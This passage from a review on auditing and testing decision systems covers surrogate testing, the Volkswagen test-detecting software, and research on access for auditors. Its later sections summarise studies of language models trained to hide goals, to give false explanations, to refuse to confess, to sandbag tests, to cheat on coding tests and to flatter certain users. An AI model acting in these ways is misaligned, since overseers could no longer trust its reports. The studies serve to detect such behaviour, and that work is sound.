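This rule reserves the resource-intensive runs for cases where the surrogate's prediction leaves it unclear whether the system passes. But e is an average error, so some errors are larger than e. If the true score is −1 and the surrogate predicts 4, the evaluator will record a pass and never run the test that would reveal the mistake. *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (Jodat, 2026) uses the same rule.

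Another approach uses the predicted boundary between passes and failures to choose the next inputs. Jodat and colleagues fit a decision tree, which splits the inputs at thresholds such as "speed above 10", and find the thresholds that separate the weakest passes from the mildest failures. They then draw new inputs from within 5% of each threshold. In their example, three inputs originally range from 0 to 20, 10 to 30 and 1 to 7. After one round, the ranges are 9.5 to 10.5, 19 to 21 and 4.75 to 5.25, so the next test comes from 1/2,400 of the original space. This is very efficient if the predicted boundary is in the right place, but a failure region elsewhere will get no tests.

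Finally, Jodat and colleagues turn the collected results into readable rules. One rule for the autopilot was that the aircraft would not reach its target altitude if the pilot kept the nose down and the throttle low for the first 300 seconds. The aircraft's handbook confirmed that the pilot must avoid both to climb, so these failures came from unreasonable test inputs rather than a fault in the autopilot.

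The rules from the first approach, in which the surrogate replaces some of the runs, predicted passes and failures with an average accuracy of 83%. They identified 88% of the failures, and 72% of the failures they predicted were real. These results were significantly better than the boundary method's. The best version fitted seven types of surrogate at once and used whichever currently had the smallest error.

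Chandar (2023), in *Machine-learning-Assisted Test Generation to Characterize Failures for Cyber-physical Systems*, reports the same 83% accuracy for rules on 15 requirements of simulated control systems, and 90% for decision trees. These figures were 16.9% and 7.1% better than with random search. The smaller gain for decision trees suggests that random tests could have achieved much of the accuracy. Chandar and Jodat worked on the method together, so the thesis is not an independent replication.

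A surrogate would probably do badly on the loan program. A thousand random applications often contain no wrong approvals, so a surrogate trained on them would learn the bank's ordinary lending rule and could predict 99.9% of the program's decisions correctly while missing the exception. The program also outputs only "approve" or "decline", with no score to show when an application is close to the boundary. Grey-box access to the score behind each decision might help, if the faulty rule affects that score.

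### Surrogates outside their data

A surrogate can be accurate on inputs like those it was fitted to and much less accurate on others. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) measured this in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* for a drone that steers around obstacles. They ran 2,716 simulations of one straight flight past two obstacles and fitted a small neural network to predict how close the drone would come to them. They then rotated and shifted other flights to line up with the straight one, so they could reuse the surrogate without refitting it.

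The surrogate's typical error was 0.50 metres on simulations of the original flight that Shrinah and colleagues had kept back, and 0.71, 1.35 and 1.46 metres on three other missions. They counted any approach closer than 1.5 metres as critical, so the typical error on the worst mission was nearly as large as the threshold.

They attribute the difference to how often the drone crossed the area with the obstacles. It crossed once on the mission with the smallest error, twice on the next and three times on the worst. The surrogate's data contained only single crossings. The choice of tests may also have contributed, because the method picks tests with low predicted distances and so tends to pick ones where the prediction is too low.

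The surrogate was still useful for finding critical cases. Of the 900 simulations it selected, 375 were critical, or 42%, compared with 265 of the 2,716 used to fit it, or about 10%. However, the 10% comes from the straight flight and the 42% from the other missions, so the two rates are not directly comparable. If the 2,716 simulations are included, finding the 375 critical cases took 3,616 simulations, which is again about 10%. The method is therefore worthwhile mainly when the evaluator can reuse the surrogate many times.

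Finding more failures may also mean finding the same kind repeatedly. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of testing two automated driving systems in three scenarios, giving each method the same amount of time. Their surrogate method was based on the one by Jodat and colleagues. They grouped the failures from all the methods into kinds and counted how many of the kinds each method had found.

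| Scenario | Realistic simulator only | With a surrogate | Choosing between two simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 76 failures, 60% of kinds | 164 failures, 11% of kinds | 247 failures, 94% of kinds |
| Another car cutting in | 129 failures, 83% of kinds | 88 failures, 17% of kinds | 177 failures, 100% of kinds |
| Changing lanes on a highway | 16 failures, 77% of kinds | 37 failures, 55% of kinds | 44 failures, 88% of kinds |

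The failure counts are averages over six runs. The surrogate found more failures than the realistic simulator alone in two of the three scenarios, but fewer kinds of failure in all three. (The paper's text reports more kinds in the highway scenario, but its own figures contradict this.) An evaluator who wants to understand how a system decides would probably learn more from 76 varied failures than from 164 similar ones.

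The last column shows Sorokin and colleagues' own method. Their model predicts whether a fast, crude simulator and a slow, realistic one will agree on whether a test passes, which is simpler than predicting how the driving system will behave. If it predicts agreement, the test runs in the fast simulator. This took 31% fewer runs of the realistic simulator than using it for every test, but it missed some failures. When they took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the realistic one, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the highway scenario.

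### The Volkswagen emissions case

Conditions missing from the data matter most when a developer has deliberately made the system behave differently under them, as Volkswagen did with the software that controlled its diesel engines.

Regulators approved new cars based mainly on laboratory tests. The car stood on rollers and followed a set schedule of speeds, which in Europe lasted just under 20 minutes and covered about 11 kilometres. The schedule was published, so every manufacturer knew it in advance. The tests measured what came out of the exhaust but did not examine the engine's software.

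In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and measured their emissions on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research organization, had commissioned the work. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car was generally at or below the limit. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in the laboratory.

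The researchers had no inside access either. They found the discrepancy by changing conditions that the official test kept fixed, but their measurements couldn't show what caused it. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators pressed it for an explanation, and said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice to the company, the software recognized a test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, then switched to settings that kept emissions low.

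Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, later worked out the details from the engine software. One check compared the distance the car had covered with the time since it started. The software kept the low-emission settings on while the two stayed close to the profile of a known test, and turned them off if the car strayed from that profile. The researchers also wrote a tool to search for such checks automatically. It flagged a potential cheating mechanism in more than 400 of about 900 versions of engine software spanning eight years.

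A tester who knew that decision model could have exposed the cheating with little effort, for example by starting the official schedule and then departing from it. Repeating the official test would have produced the same clean result every time.

In 2016, the European Union adopted Regulation 2016/646, which limited emissions of nitrogen oxides on the road, at first to 2.1 times the laboratory limit and later to 1.5 times. It also required manufacturers to give the approval authority a confidential description of how the engine controls emissions. The description must cover the normal strategy and every "auxiliary" strategy that replaces or modifies it under particular conditions, such as cold weather. For each auxiliary strategy, the manufacturer must state what it changes and under which conditions it operates. The manufacturer must also say which strategies are likely to be active during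 the official tests.

An authority can use this information to choose its own test conditions. If the documents describe a strategy that reduces exhaust cleaning below 10°C, testers can measure the car's emissions at 12°C and again at 8°C. A dishonest manufacturer could leave a strategy out, but the omission would break the rule, and the road tests might still reveal the strategy.

The effect of the documentation requirement is hard to separate from that of the road limits, because the same regulation introduced both. Confidentiality makes it harder still, since outside researchers can't compare the documents with how the cars behave.

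### Getting access to a proprietary system

Most developers have no such duty to explain their systems, so the people who have to approve a system may not know how it works even when its developer does. Porter and colleagues had dealt with military programmes that refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions. The same programmes would not let testers attach recording equipment, in case it revealed the algorithms, so the testers could not infer the design from data either.

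In their 2020 roadmap, Porter and colleagues therefore wanted the Defense Department to secure rights to the decision software and the data it produces, although they admitted that the department had failed to get such rights before. In December 2024 the department issued Manual 5000.101, on the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, so an evaluator on a defence project should check its current requirements first.

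It is easier to agree on access before the contract is signed than after. An evaluator could ask for:

- a list of the decisions the system makes and the information it uses for each
- a diagram of the modules, with permission to record what passes between them and to insert test inputs
- the code or rules and, for a learned system, the weights or a way to run experiments on them
- a description of the training data, including the situations it doesn't cover
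- every condition under which the system changes its mode or settings, including any that would make it behave differently during a test
- earlier test results, including the failures, and the test cases that developers used to tune the system
- logs that record each decision in use together with the inputs behind it.

A developer who won't hand over the weights may still agree to share the module diagram and the list of conditions. These are often enough to start choosing tests, and they reveal much less of the developer's intellectual property.

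## How much inside access improves the tests

A developer may refuse some of the access an evaluator asks for, and the evaluator has limited time to study the rest, so it helps to know which kinds of access are likely to lead to better tests. Researchers have argued about this on principle, and some have also measured it by hiding rules or faults in systems and giving auditors different kinds of access.

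### The argument over queries

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a system cannot audit it rigorously. There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses are unreliable for failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as backdoors. These auditors also can't test a chatbot's safety filter separately from the model behind it. When they find a failure, they learn little about its cause, so the developer may train the system on the failing examples and leave the underlying fault in place.

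White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently. In an image classifier, the gradient shows how to change each pixel to push the output towards a wrong answer, so auditors don't have to try changes at random. This is harder with text, because a word can't change by a small amount, and Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. But researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading closed models of 2023, using the internals of an open model. Auditors who can fine-tune a model can also check whether a little extra training brings back harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove.

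Documents also help auditors choose tests. If they show that a developer trained a system on the judgments of an unrepresentative group of people, auditors know which biases to test for. If they include the developer's own test results, auditors can spend their time on other tests.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) instead ask what kind of access provides evidence about the particular system under audit, and conclude that auditors should get at least black-box access. The same training data, training procedure or network design can produce many different models. A fault in the data therefore only suggests how the finished system might behave, whereas an answer to a query shows what that system did. Queries also reveal few trade secrets, and auditors can reuse them when the developer replaces the model with one that takes the same inputs.

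They don't claim that it is always enough. Their example is Facebook's News Feed, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the ranking objective could have questioned that weight much earlier.

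They overstate one argument for queries, which is that human recruiters can hide their prejudices from an auditor, whereas the results of querying an AI system are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. Volkswagen's engine software, for example, detected the official test and behaved differently on the road. A query shows what the system does under the conditions of the query, and an auditor needs some other reason to believe that it does the same in practice.

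The two papers are compatible, since one calls for query access as a minimum and the other calls for more. Neither measures how much the extra access improves an audit.

### Predicting a hidden rule from ten decisions

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 small language models to follow hidden rules and measured how well an auditor could predict the models' decisions. Each input described a case using ten fields, such as a car's brand, colour and horsepower, and the model answered yes or no. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of these fields.

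The auditor consisted of two larger language models. One was given ten random inputs with the small model's answers and wrote a rule that seemed to explain them. The other applied that rule to 90 new inputs. In some runs, the auditor also received the output of one white-box tool for the same ten inputs.

Many earlier comparisons had not checked whether an auditor could do just as well by asking the model to explain itself. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully and a third to give a confident explanation that named the wrong fields. The rest were not trained to explain their rule. To get an explanation, the auditor supplied the start of a reply, such as "yes, because", and let the model continue. The table shows how many of the new decisions each auditor predicted correctly.

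| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| One of four other white-box tools | 73.3–74.9% | 70.7–73.5% | 74.9–75.5% |
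| No inside access, but knowledge that the rule is a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

The margins of error are about two points either way. When the explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, the two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools gave no reliable improvement. With only three decisions to learn from instead of ten, relevance patching added about ten points.

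The last row comes from a simple program that takes a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten answers. Without access to the model's internals, it did about as well as plain gradients. An evaluator who learns from a design document what kind of rule a system uses may therefore gain as much as one who gets the weights.

Gradients would probably help an evaluator choose tests more than these accuracies suggest. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the auditor identified the fields in the rule, where 100% means naming every right field and no wrong ones. For rules with four fields and no trained explanation, relevance patching raised this score from 34% to 57%. Prediction accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%, because the auditor still had trouble working out the exact thresholds. But an evaluator who knows which fields to vary can find the thresholds by experiment. In the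 loan program, an evaluator who knew that the special rule depends on income band, account age and channel could try all 1,000 combinations.

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues then had each tool score the fields by importance and worked out what the scores depended on. With relevance patching, 56% of the variation in scores depended on whether the field was part of the rule. With the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, about 2% did, while 47% depended on which field it was. The logit lens was mostly detecting that the model had read the car's colour, which the model does whether or not the colour affects the decision.

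This limits an argument that Casper and colleagues make for white-box access. They imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' political views. If the chatbot's activations contain no information about whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is strong evidence that the chatbot doesn't treat the two groups differently. But finding such information wouldn't tell the auditor whether it affects the answers.

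The experiment used a small model, clearly labelled fields and simple rules, all of which should help a white-box tool. But the auditors had to work with random queries. An auditor who could choose each query based on the previous answers might learn more from ten queries and need the tools less.

### A limit on what a white-box tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any white-box tool can improve predictions. Let D be the queries and answers that the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Then

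0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has D, V and X. The unit here is the nat, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

To see where the upper limit comes from, suppose the auditor puts the chance of a "yes" at p and revises it to q after seeing the tool's output. The best guess is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, so the output can raise this probability by at most the gap between p and q. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds this gap by the square root of half the divergence between the two beliefs. The average divergence is the mutual information, and averaging over all cases gives the formula.

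If the model's explanation is already true and complete, the auditor can work out every decision from it, so the mutual information is zero and no tool can help. Otherwise, the formula rarely rules out a gain, because an improvement of five percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth of the information in a fair coin toss.

The lower limit of zero applies to an ideal predictor, which can ignore a useless tool, but such a tool can mislead real auditors. Circuit tracing maps how a network's internal features influence one another. With true explanations, auditors who received its output scored 70.7%, compared with 73.0% for auditors with no tool.

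Average accuracy also understates the value of inside access when failures are rare. Someone who already knows the bank's ordinary lending rule would predict decisions on random applications only a tenth of a percentage point more accurately after reading the loan program's code, even though the code would reveal the entire fault.

### Auditing clinical models with unlimited queries

Two studies from Tianjin Medical University let the auditor make unlimited queries. In the earlier one, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small neural networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted a relationship in most of the networks for the auditor to find, such as a risk of death that rose only when two laboratory values were both high. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI.

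When Astra saw the weights as text and had no tools, it found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found the two-value relationship in one run out of three. With a calculator that could run code, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. In 12 of those runs, the calculator gave it only the network's predictions, and its descriptions were as accurate as when it had the weights.

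Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, then repeated the test on models trained with real data from about 11,700 stroke patients. They trained eight models of four types to predict death or disability, and made three faulty copies of each. Every copy had one planted fault:

- It predicted too low a risk for one group of patients.
- It reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that drowsiness, for example, lowered the predicted risk.
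- It had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were faulty. It could send any patient descriptions and receive the predictions. It found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 runs on faulty models. The three misses were all on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. Since the three runs on a model always agreed, the result amounts to 23 successes out of 24 faulty models.

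A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24. But they knew the three kinds of fault when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of fault, but it had to supply the medical knowledge itself. The study therefore doesn't show how well either the script or Astra would find a fault of an unexpected kind.

The weights made little difference. Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model, and Liu and Yang measured how much of the variation in the model's predictions the formula reproduced. For the two neural networks without a planted fault, the share was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. Only six runs included the weights, and none of those were on a model with a planted fault, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether weights help to find faults.

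The auditor also reported many problems that Liu and Yang had not planted. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test Liu and Yang had set in advance, though they had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass. About 15% of the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find in the model. Astra usually put the planted fault at the top of its list, but it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. An evaluator who uses such an auditor should have a program check each report before a person reviews it.

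The result may also depend on what the queries returned. The calculator gave the exact log-odds of the outcome, a continuous score that shows even small changes in risk. The loan program's evaluator would learn less from each query unless the bank also shared the score behind each decision.

### Language models trained to hide a behaviour

A language model can take almost any text as input, so an auditor can't simply vary its inputs one by one. Researchers study this case with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden goal or habit and challenge others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in 2025 with four teams that had different levels of access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in how the model earned its training rewards. It also cites a game by Taylor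 and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and nobody can repeat the game with people who know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the teams with an automated investigator that could chat with the model, analyse data and use white-box tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many investigators working in parallel raised this to 42%, so more searching made a large difference with the same access.

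AuditBench extends the approach to 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, using a milder method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour.

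With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best results, 52% to 58%, came from three black-box tools in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all. The tools made the model under test continue plain text, finish a reply the investigator had begun, or write the next message as if it were the user. An ordinary chat window allows none of these, so this access is worth asking for even if the developer won't share any internals.

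White-box tools helped with only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, the tools lowered success by nearly four percentage points. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

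Some of these poor results may reflect the investigator's limits. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A white-box tool found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of the tools.

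Finding one behaviour depended largely on guessing the right query. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat, and no white-box tool helped. When the investigator made the model write messages as the user, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the milder training.

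### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Inside access has been much more useful when auditors could also examine the model from before fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the differences in their activations over the first five tokens, or word fragments. They translated these differences into words and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what it had learned. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the differences translated into words such as "culinary", and adding them made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke.

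An automated auditor with this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with both versions, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. However, all 33 models were fine-tuned on one narrow subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect, so auditors should expect less from this method for models trained on varied data.

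They may not need the activations either. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the two versions give to each possible next token. It found more words related to the fine-tuning than the activation method did, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar result on the AuditBench models. A method that used the difference in weights worked well for models trained on documents but hardly helped with those trained on conversations. A method that compared only output scores matched it, and also worked without the earlier version, by comparing the model's scores with those it gave when instructed to behave safely.

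### Matching the request to the system

The number of useful queries probably explains much of the difference between these results. Liu and Yang's auditor could examine 25 inputs any number of times and receive an exact score each time, while Zhong and colleagues' auditor received ten yes-or-no answers. It was also fairly obvious what to try in the clinical models. Changing "drowsy" from 0 to 1 immediately shows whether the risk moves in the wrong direction. No similarly simple check would lead an auditor to try telling a chatbot that they work at Anthropic.

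The table suggests what to ask for in different situations.

| Situation | Access most worth requesting |
|---|---|
| The inputs are few and well defined, and queries are cheap | Automated queries that return the score behind each decision |
| Queries to a neural network are slow or expensive | Gradients, to find out which inputs affect the decision |
| The developer has fine-tuned an existing language model | Output scores from the versions before and after fine-tuning |
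| A chatbot may have a hidden habit | Many automated queries, including control over the start of the reply |
| The system may recognize tests, or someone may have planted a trigger | Code or weights, training data, and every condition that changes the system's behaviour |
| Users will be able to modify the model | Fine-tuning |

These are starting points, because most of the evidence comes from faults that researchers planted. Before committing to an expensive tool, an evaluator can run a similar trial by planting a known rule or fault in a copy of the system, or in a similar one, and checking whether the tool helps a colleague find it.

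Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much further access it needs. The evaluator first states what the audit will presume and how strong the evidence must be to overturn that presumption, then works out what access could produce that evidence. Suppose a regulator presumes a loan program discriminates until the bank shows otherwise. The bank then has a reason to offer more access if queries can't settle the matter. If the regulator instead presumes the program is fair, the auditor has to find evidence of discrimination and needs the access to do so.

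### What laws and developers allow

Laws that require audits often specify little about access. Cen and Alur surveyed several of them in 2024 and looked closely at New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The auditor normally uses historical data, and may use specially made test data only if there isn't enough historical data. An auditor can therefore comply without sending the tool an input of their own, which is less than black-box access.

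Other laws protect the developer's secrets. California's privacy law requires some businesses to submit risk assessments but lets them withhold trade secrets. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, and requires the auditors to keep what they learn confidential.

When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, developers of the most advanced AI models could largely decide for themselves whether to give outside auditors access. As far as the public knew, developers had only let these auditors query the models and read limited documents, such as short summaries of a model's design and test results. Some had also lobbied against wider access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and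 colleagues call unsubstantiated.

Developers who worry about leaks can still allow a thorough audit. They can invite auditors to work on their premises, as nuclear sites do with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, or require confidentiality, as companies do with financial auditors. Casper and colleagues also describe giving the auditor full access to a mock version of the model and its data. The auditor writes and debugs the tests on the mock version, and the developer runs them on the real one. A bank could provide a mock loan program with the same fields as the real one but invented rules. The auditor could use it to prepare a test that reads internal scores, while the real program stays on the bank's servers.

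## Choosing test points to suit the kind of method

An evaluator can choose many of the test points knowing only what kind of method a system uses. A list of rules, a scoring formula and a neural network might agree on nearly every loan application, but they tend to fail on different ones. A test that represents millions of applications under one method may represent very few under another.

### Ordered rules

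A rule-based program often works down a list and applies the first rule that matches the input. It tends to go wrong when an input matches two rules with opposite decisions, matches no rule, or falls under an exception that wasn't meant to cover it.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes two problems in programs meant to make machines behave ethically. Some of these programs use a governor, a module that checks each planned action against a set of rules and blocks any action that breaks one. Even simple contradictions made it hard to guarantee what a governor would do. Designers also had to choose the rules in advance, so a governor could meet a situation that no rule covered.

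Suppose a loan program has 20 rules, ten that approve and ten that decline. Only 100 of the 190 possible pairs combine an approving rule with a declining one and so can conflict, and some of those can't apply to the same applicant. The evaluator needs one application for each remaining pair. The result shows which of the two rules comes first, and the program will make the same decision on every application that meets those two rules and no rule higher on the list. One more application, which meets none of the 20 rules, shows the default decision.

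Each exception needs its own test, and one test is enough for the loan program's special phone rule. Most random applications would be wasted because they would trigger the same few common rules.

### Nearest precedents

A precedent-based program stores past cases and gives a new input the decision of the most similar one. Each precedent determines the decision for every input closer to it than to any other precedent, so one wrongly decided precedent can cause errors throughout that region. The program is least reliable for inputs far from every precedent, where the most similar case may not be similar at all, and for inputs between precedents with opposite decisions.

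Suppose a bank approved an applicant in debt band 2 and declined an otherwise identical one in band 8. The program will switch from approving to declining at about band 5, only because that is midway between the two old records. Nobody at the bank decided that lending should stop there, so it is worth having a loan officer review test cases in bands 4, 5 and 6.

The measure of similarity also needs a test. If the program measures income in pounds and debt in bands from 1 to 10, a £10 difference in income counts for more than the whole range of debt. The evaluator can check for this with an applicant whose income matches one precedent and whose debt matches another with the opposite outcome. Exact copies of stored cases are of little use as tests, since they show only that the program can look up a record.

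### Objectives that differ from the intention

A planner predicts the outcome of each available action and picks the action that scores best on some objective. It goes wrong when the best-scoring action is not the one that the people who set the objective wanted.

Suppose a clinic's planner orders patients to minimize their average wait. Six patients need ten minutes each, and a seventh, urgent patient needs an hour. The average wait is 30 minutes if the urgent patient goes last and about 73 minutes if they go first, so the planner puts the urgent patient last. This test represents every morning on which the urgent case is also the longest. Testing with an urgent patient who needs only five minutes would not reveal the problem, because the planner would put that patient first anyway.

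Test cases should also check the numbers inside the objective. Nallur describes a robot, built by Vanderelst and Winfield, that simulated the results of its plans every few seconds. It gave the largest penalty to harming a person, a smaller one to disobeying an order and the smallest to damaging itself. A small coding error could have reversed these priorities. Three test situations, each forcing the robot to choose between two of the penalties, would reveal this. If the penalties are in the right order but the robot still chooses badly, its predictions may be wrong, so the evaluator should compare them with what actually happened.

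### Misleading cues in trained networks

A trained network may have learned a shortcut, like the car that detected a rise in the ground instead of the edge of the road. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives the example of a lung-cancer model that might respond to pen marks on X-rays. X-rays with both a tumour and marks, or with neither, can't show which of the two the model uses. The evaluator needs X-rays that have one without the other, and ideally the same X-ray with and without the marks.

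### Weighted scores

A scoring formula multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant and compares the total with a cutoff. With ten inputs, the score is

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀.

The formula has eleven unknowns, the ten weights and the constant b. If the system reports the exact score, eleven independent queries determine the whole function. Queries are independent if the evaluator can't use the formula to work out any query's score from the scores of the others.

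Suppose a bank scores applicants with a formula that takes ten numerical inputs, each in a band from 1 to 10, and approves anyone who scores at least 320. The evaluator starts with an applicant in band 1 for every input, who scores 300, then runs ten more queries, each raising a single input to band 10. Raising income gives 408, so income is worth (408 − 300)/9 = 12 points a band. The same calculation gives −4 points a band for missed payments (which score 264), −3 for existing debt (273) and −2 for recent credit applications (282). The other six queries give the remaining weights.

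The evaluator can now calculate the score of all ten billion possible applicants, provided the formula is linear. Every further query tests that assumption. The best queries change several inputs at once, because none of the first eleven did. For an applicant with the top income and the worst record on all three warning signs, the prediction is 300 + 108 − 36 − 27 − 18 = 327. A reported score of 327 would support the linear model, while a score of 250 would show that warning signs lower the score more in combination than they do separately.

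A few agreeing scores don't prove that the formula is linear everywhere, because random checks would probably miss an override like the loan program's.

The same applicant also shows where weighted scores tend to go wrong. The bank approves the applicant at 327 points because one large factor outweighs three warnings. The eleven queries show only what the formula does, so a loan officer should judge whether the approval is right. That judgment applies to every applicant whose income makes up for a bad record in the same way.

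Extreme values are worth testing for a similar reason. If the formula read income in pounds, at 12 points per £10,000, an extra zero that turned £40,000 into £400,000 would add 432 points and get almost anyone a loan. Near-ties, such as applicants at 319, 320 and 321 points, show whether the cutoff is where the bank wants it. Testing middling applicants far from the cutoff is unnecessary once the weights are known, because the tester can calculate their scores.

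If the system rounds scores to whole numbers, each difference can be off by a point, so the evaluator should raise an input by nine bands rather than one and divide the change in score by nine. If the bands are just labels, such as ten application channels, each label needs its own weight, so ten such fields take 1 + 10 × 9 = 91 queries.

### The cost of yes/no answers

An "approve" or "decline" answer carries at most one bit of information, while a whole-number score from 0 to 999 can carry almost ten.

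The evaluator can still find the weights by looking for the point where the decision flips. If income can take 1,000 values, one query in the middle of the range shows which half contains the flip, each further query halves the remaining range, and ten queries locate it. Doing this for all ten inputs takes about a hundred queries instead of eleven. Each search must start from an applicant near the cutoff, because otherwise an input with a small weight may never change the decision.

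Even then, the answers determine the weights only relative to one another, because doubling every weight, the constant and the cutoff would leave every decision the same.

### How many queries a known kind of model needs

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) worked out how much it helps an auditor to know the kind of model. In their setting, a regulator wants to estimate the difference between a lender's approval rates for two groups to within a margin ε. The regulator knows the model's class, such as all weighted scores with a cutoff, and how applicants' characteristics vary in each group. It can send the model any input and gets back a yes or no.

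Random sampling ignores the class and needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε². A margin of one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 38,000 queries if the lender approves around half of each group. For weighted scores with inputs that follow a bell curve in each group, Yan and Zhang search for each input's flip point and calculate the approval rates from the result. The number of queries then grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. Their formula gives between 500 and 600 queries for ten inputs and the same margin. They also proved that no method can beat the better of these two approaches by more than logarithmic factors.

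To find inputs with tiny weights, the method queries the system with extreme applicants. In this example, some would be about 31,000 standard deviations from the average, and a real lender's system would probably reject them as errors.

For other classes, the regulator can keep a list of every model that fits the answers so far. It chooses the query that leaves the fewest queries still to make in the worst case, and stops when all the remaining models give nearly the same difference between the groups. Finding that query can take too much computing to be practical, so Yan and Zhang also give a faster method that may need more queries.

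An estimate made this way holds even if the lender later switches to another model in the class that gives the same answers to the regulator's queries. A random sample does not guarantee this. Suppose one group has 200 possible applicants, and the lender's class contains a model for every way of approving and declining them. The regulator queries 100 at random and finds that 50 get loans. The lender can approve or decline all the others without contradicting any answer, so the true approval rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

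Knowing the class helps less as the class gets richer. Richness is often measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for each possible pattern of decisions. Yan and Zhang proved that when the VC dimension is much larger than 1/ε², there are always some models and populations for which random sampling is close to the best any auditor can do. Godinot (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, similarly found that no strategy beats random sampling when a lender or web platform may switch models and those models can fit any data. Large neural networks can fit almost any data, so knowing that a system is a large network does little to reduce the queries needed to estimate an average. These theorems concern averages, so an evaluator may still find individual failures quickly by testing a suspected cue.

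### Queries that return an explanation

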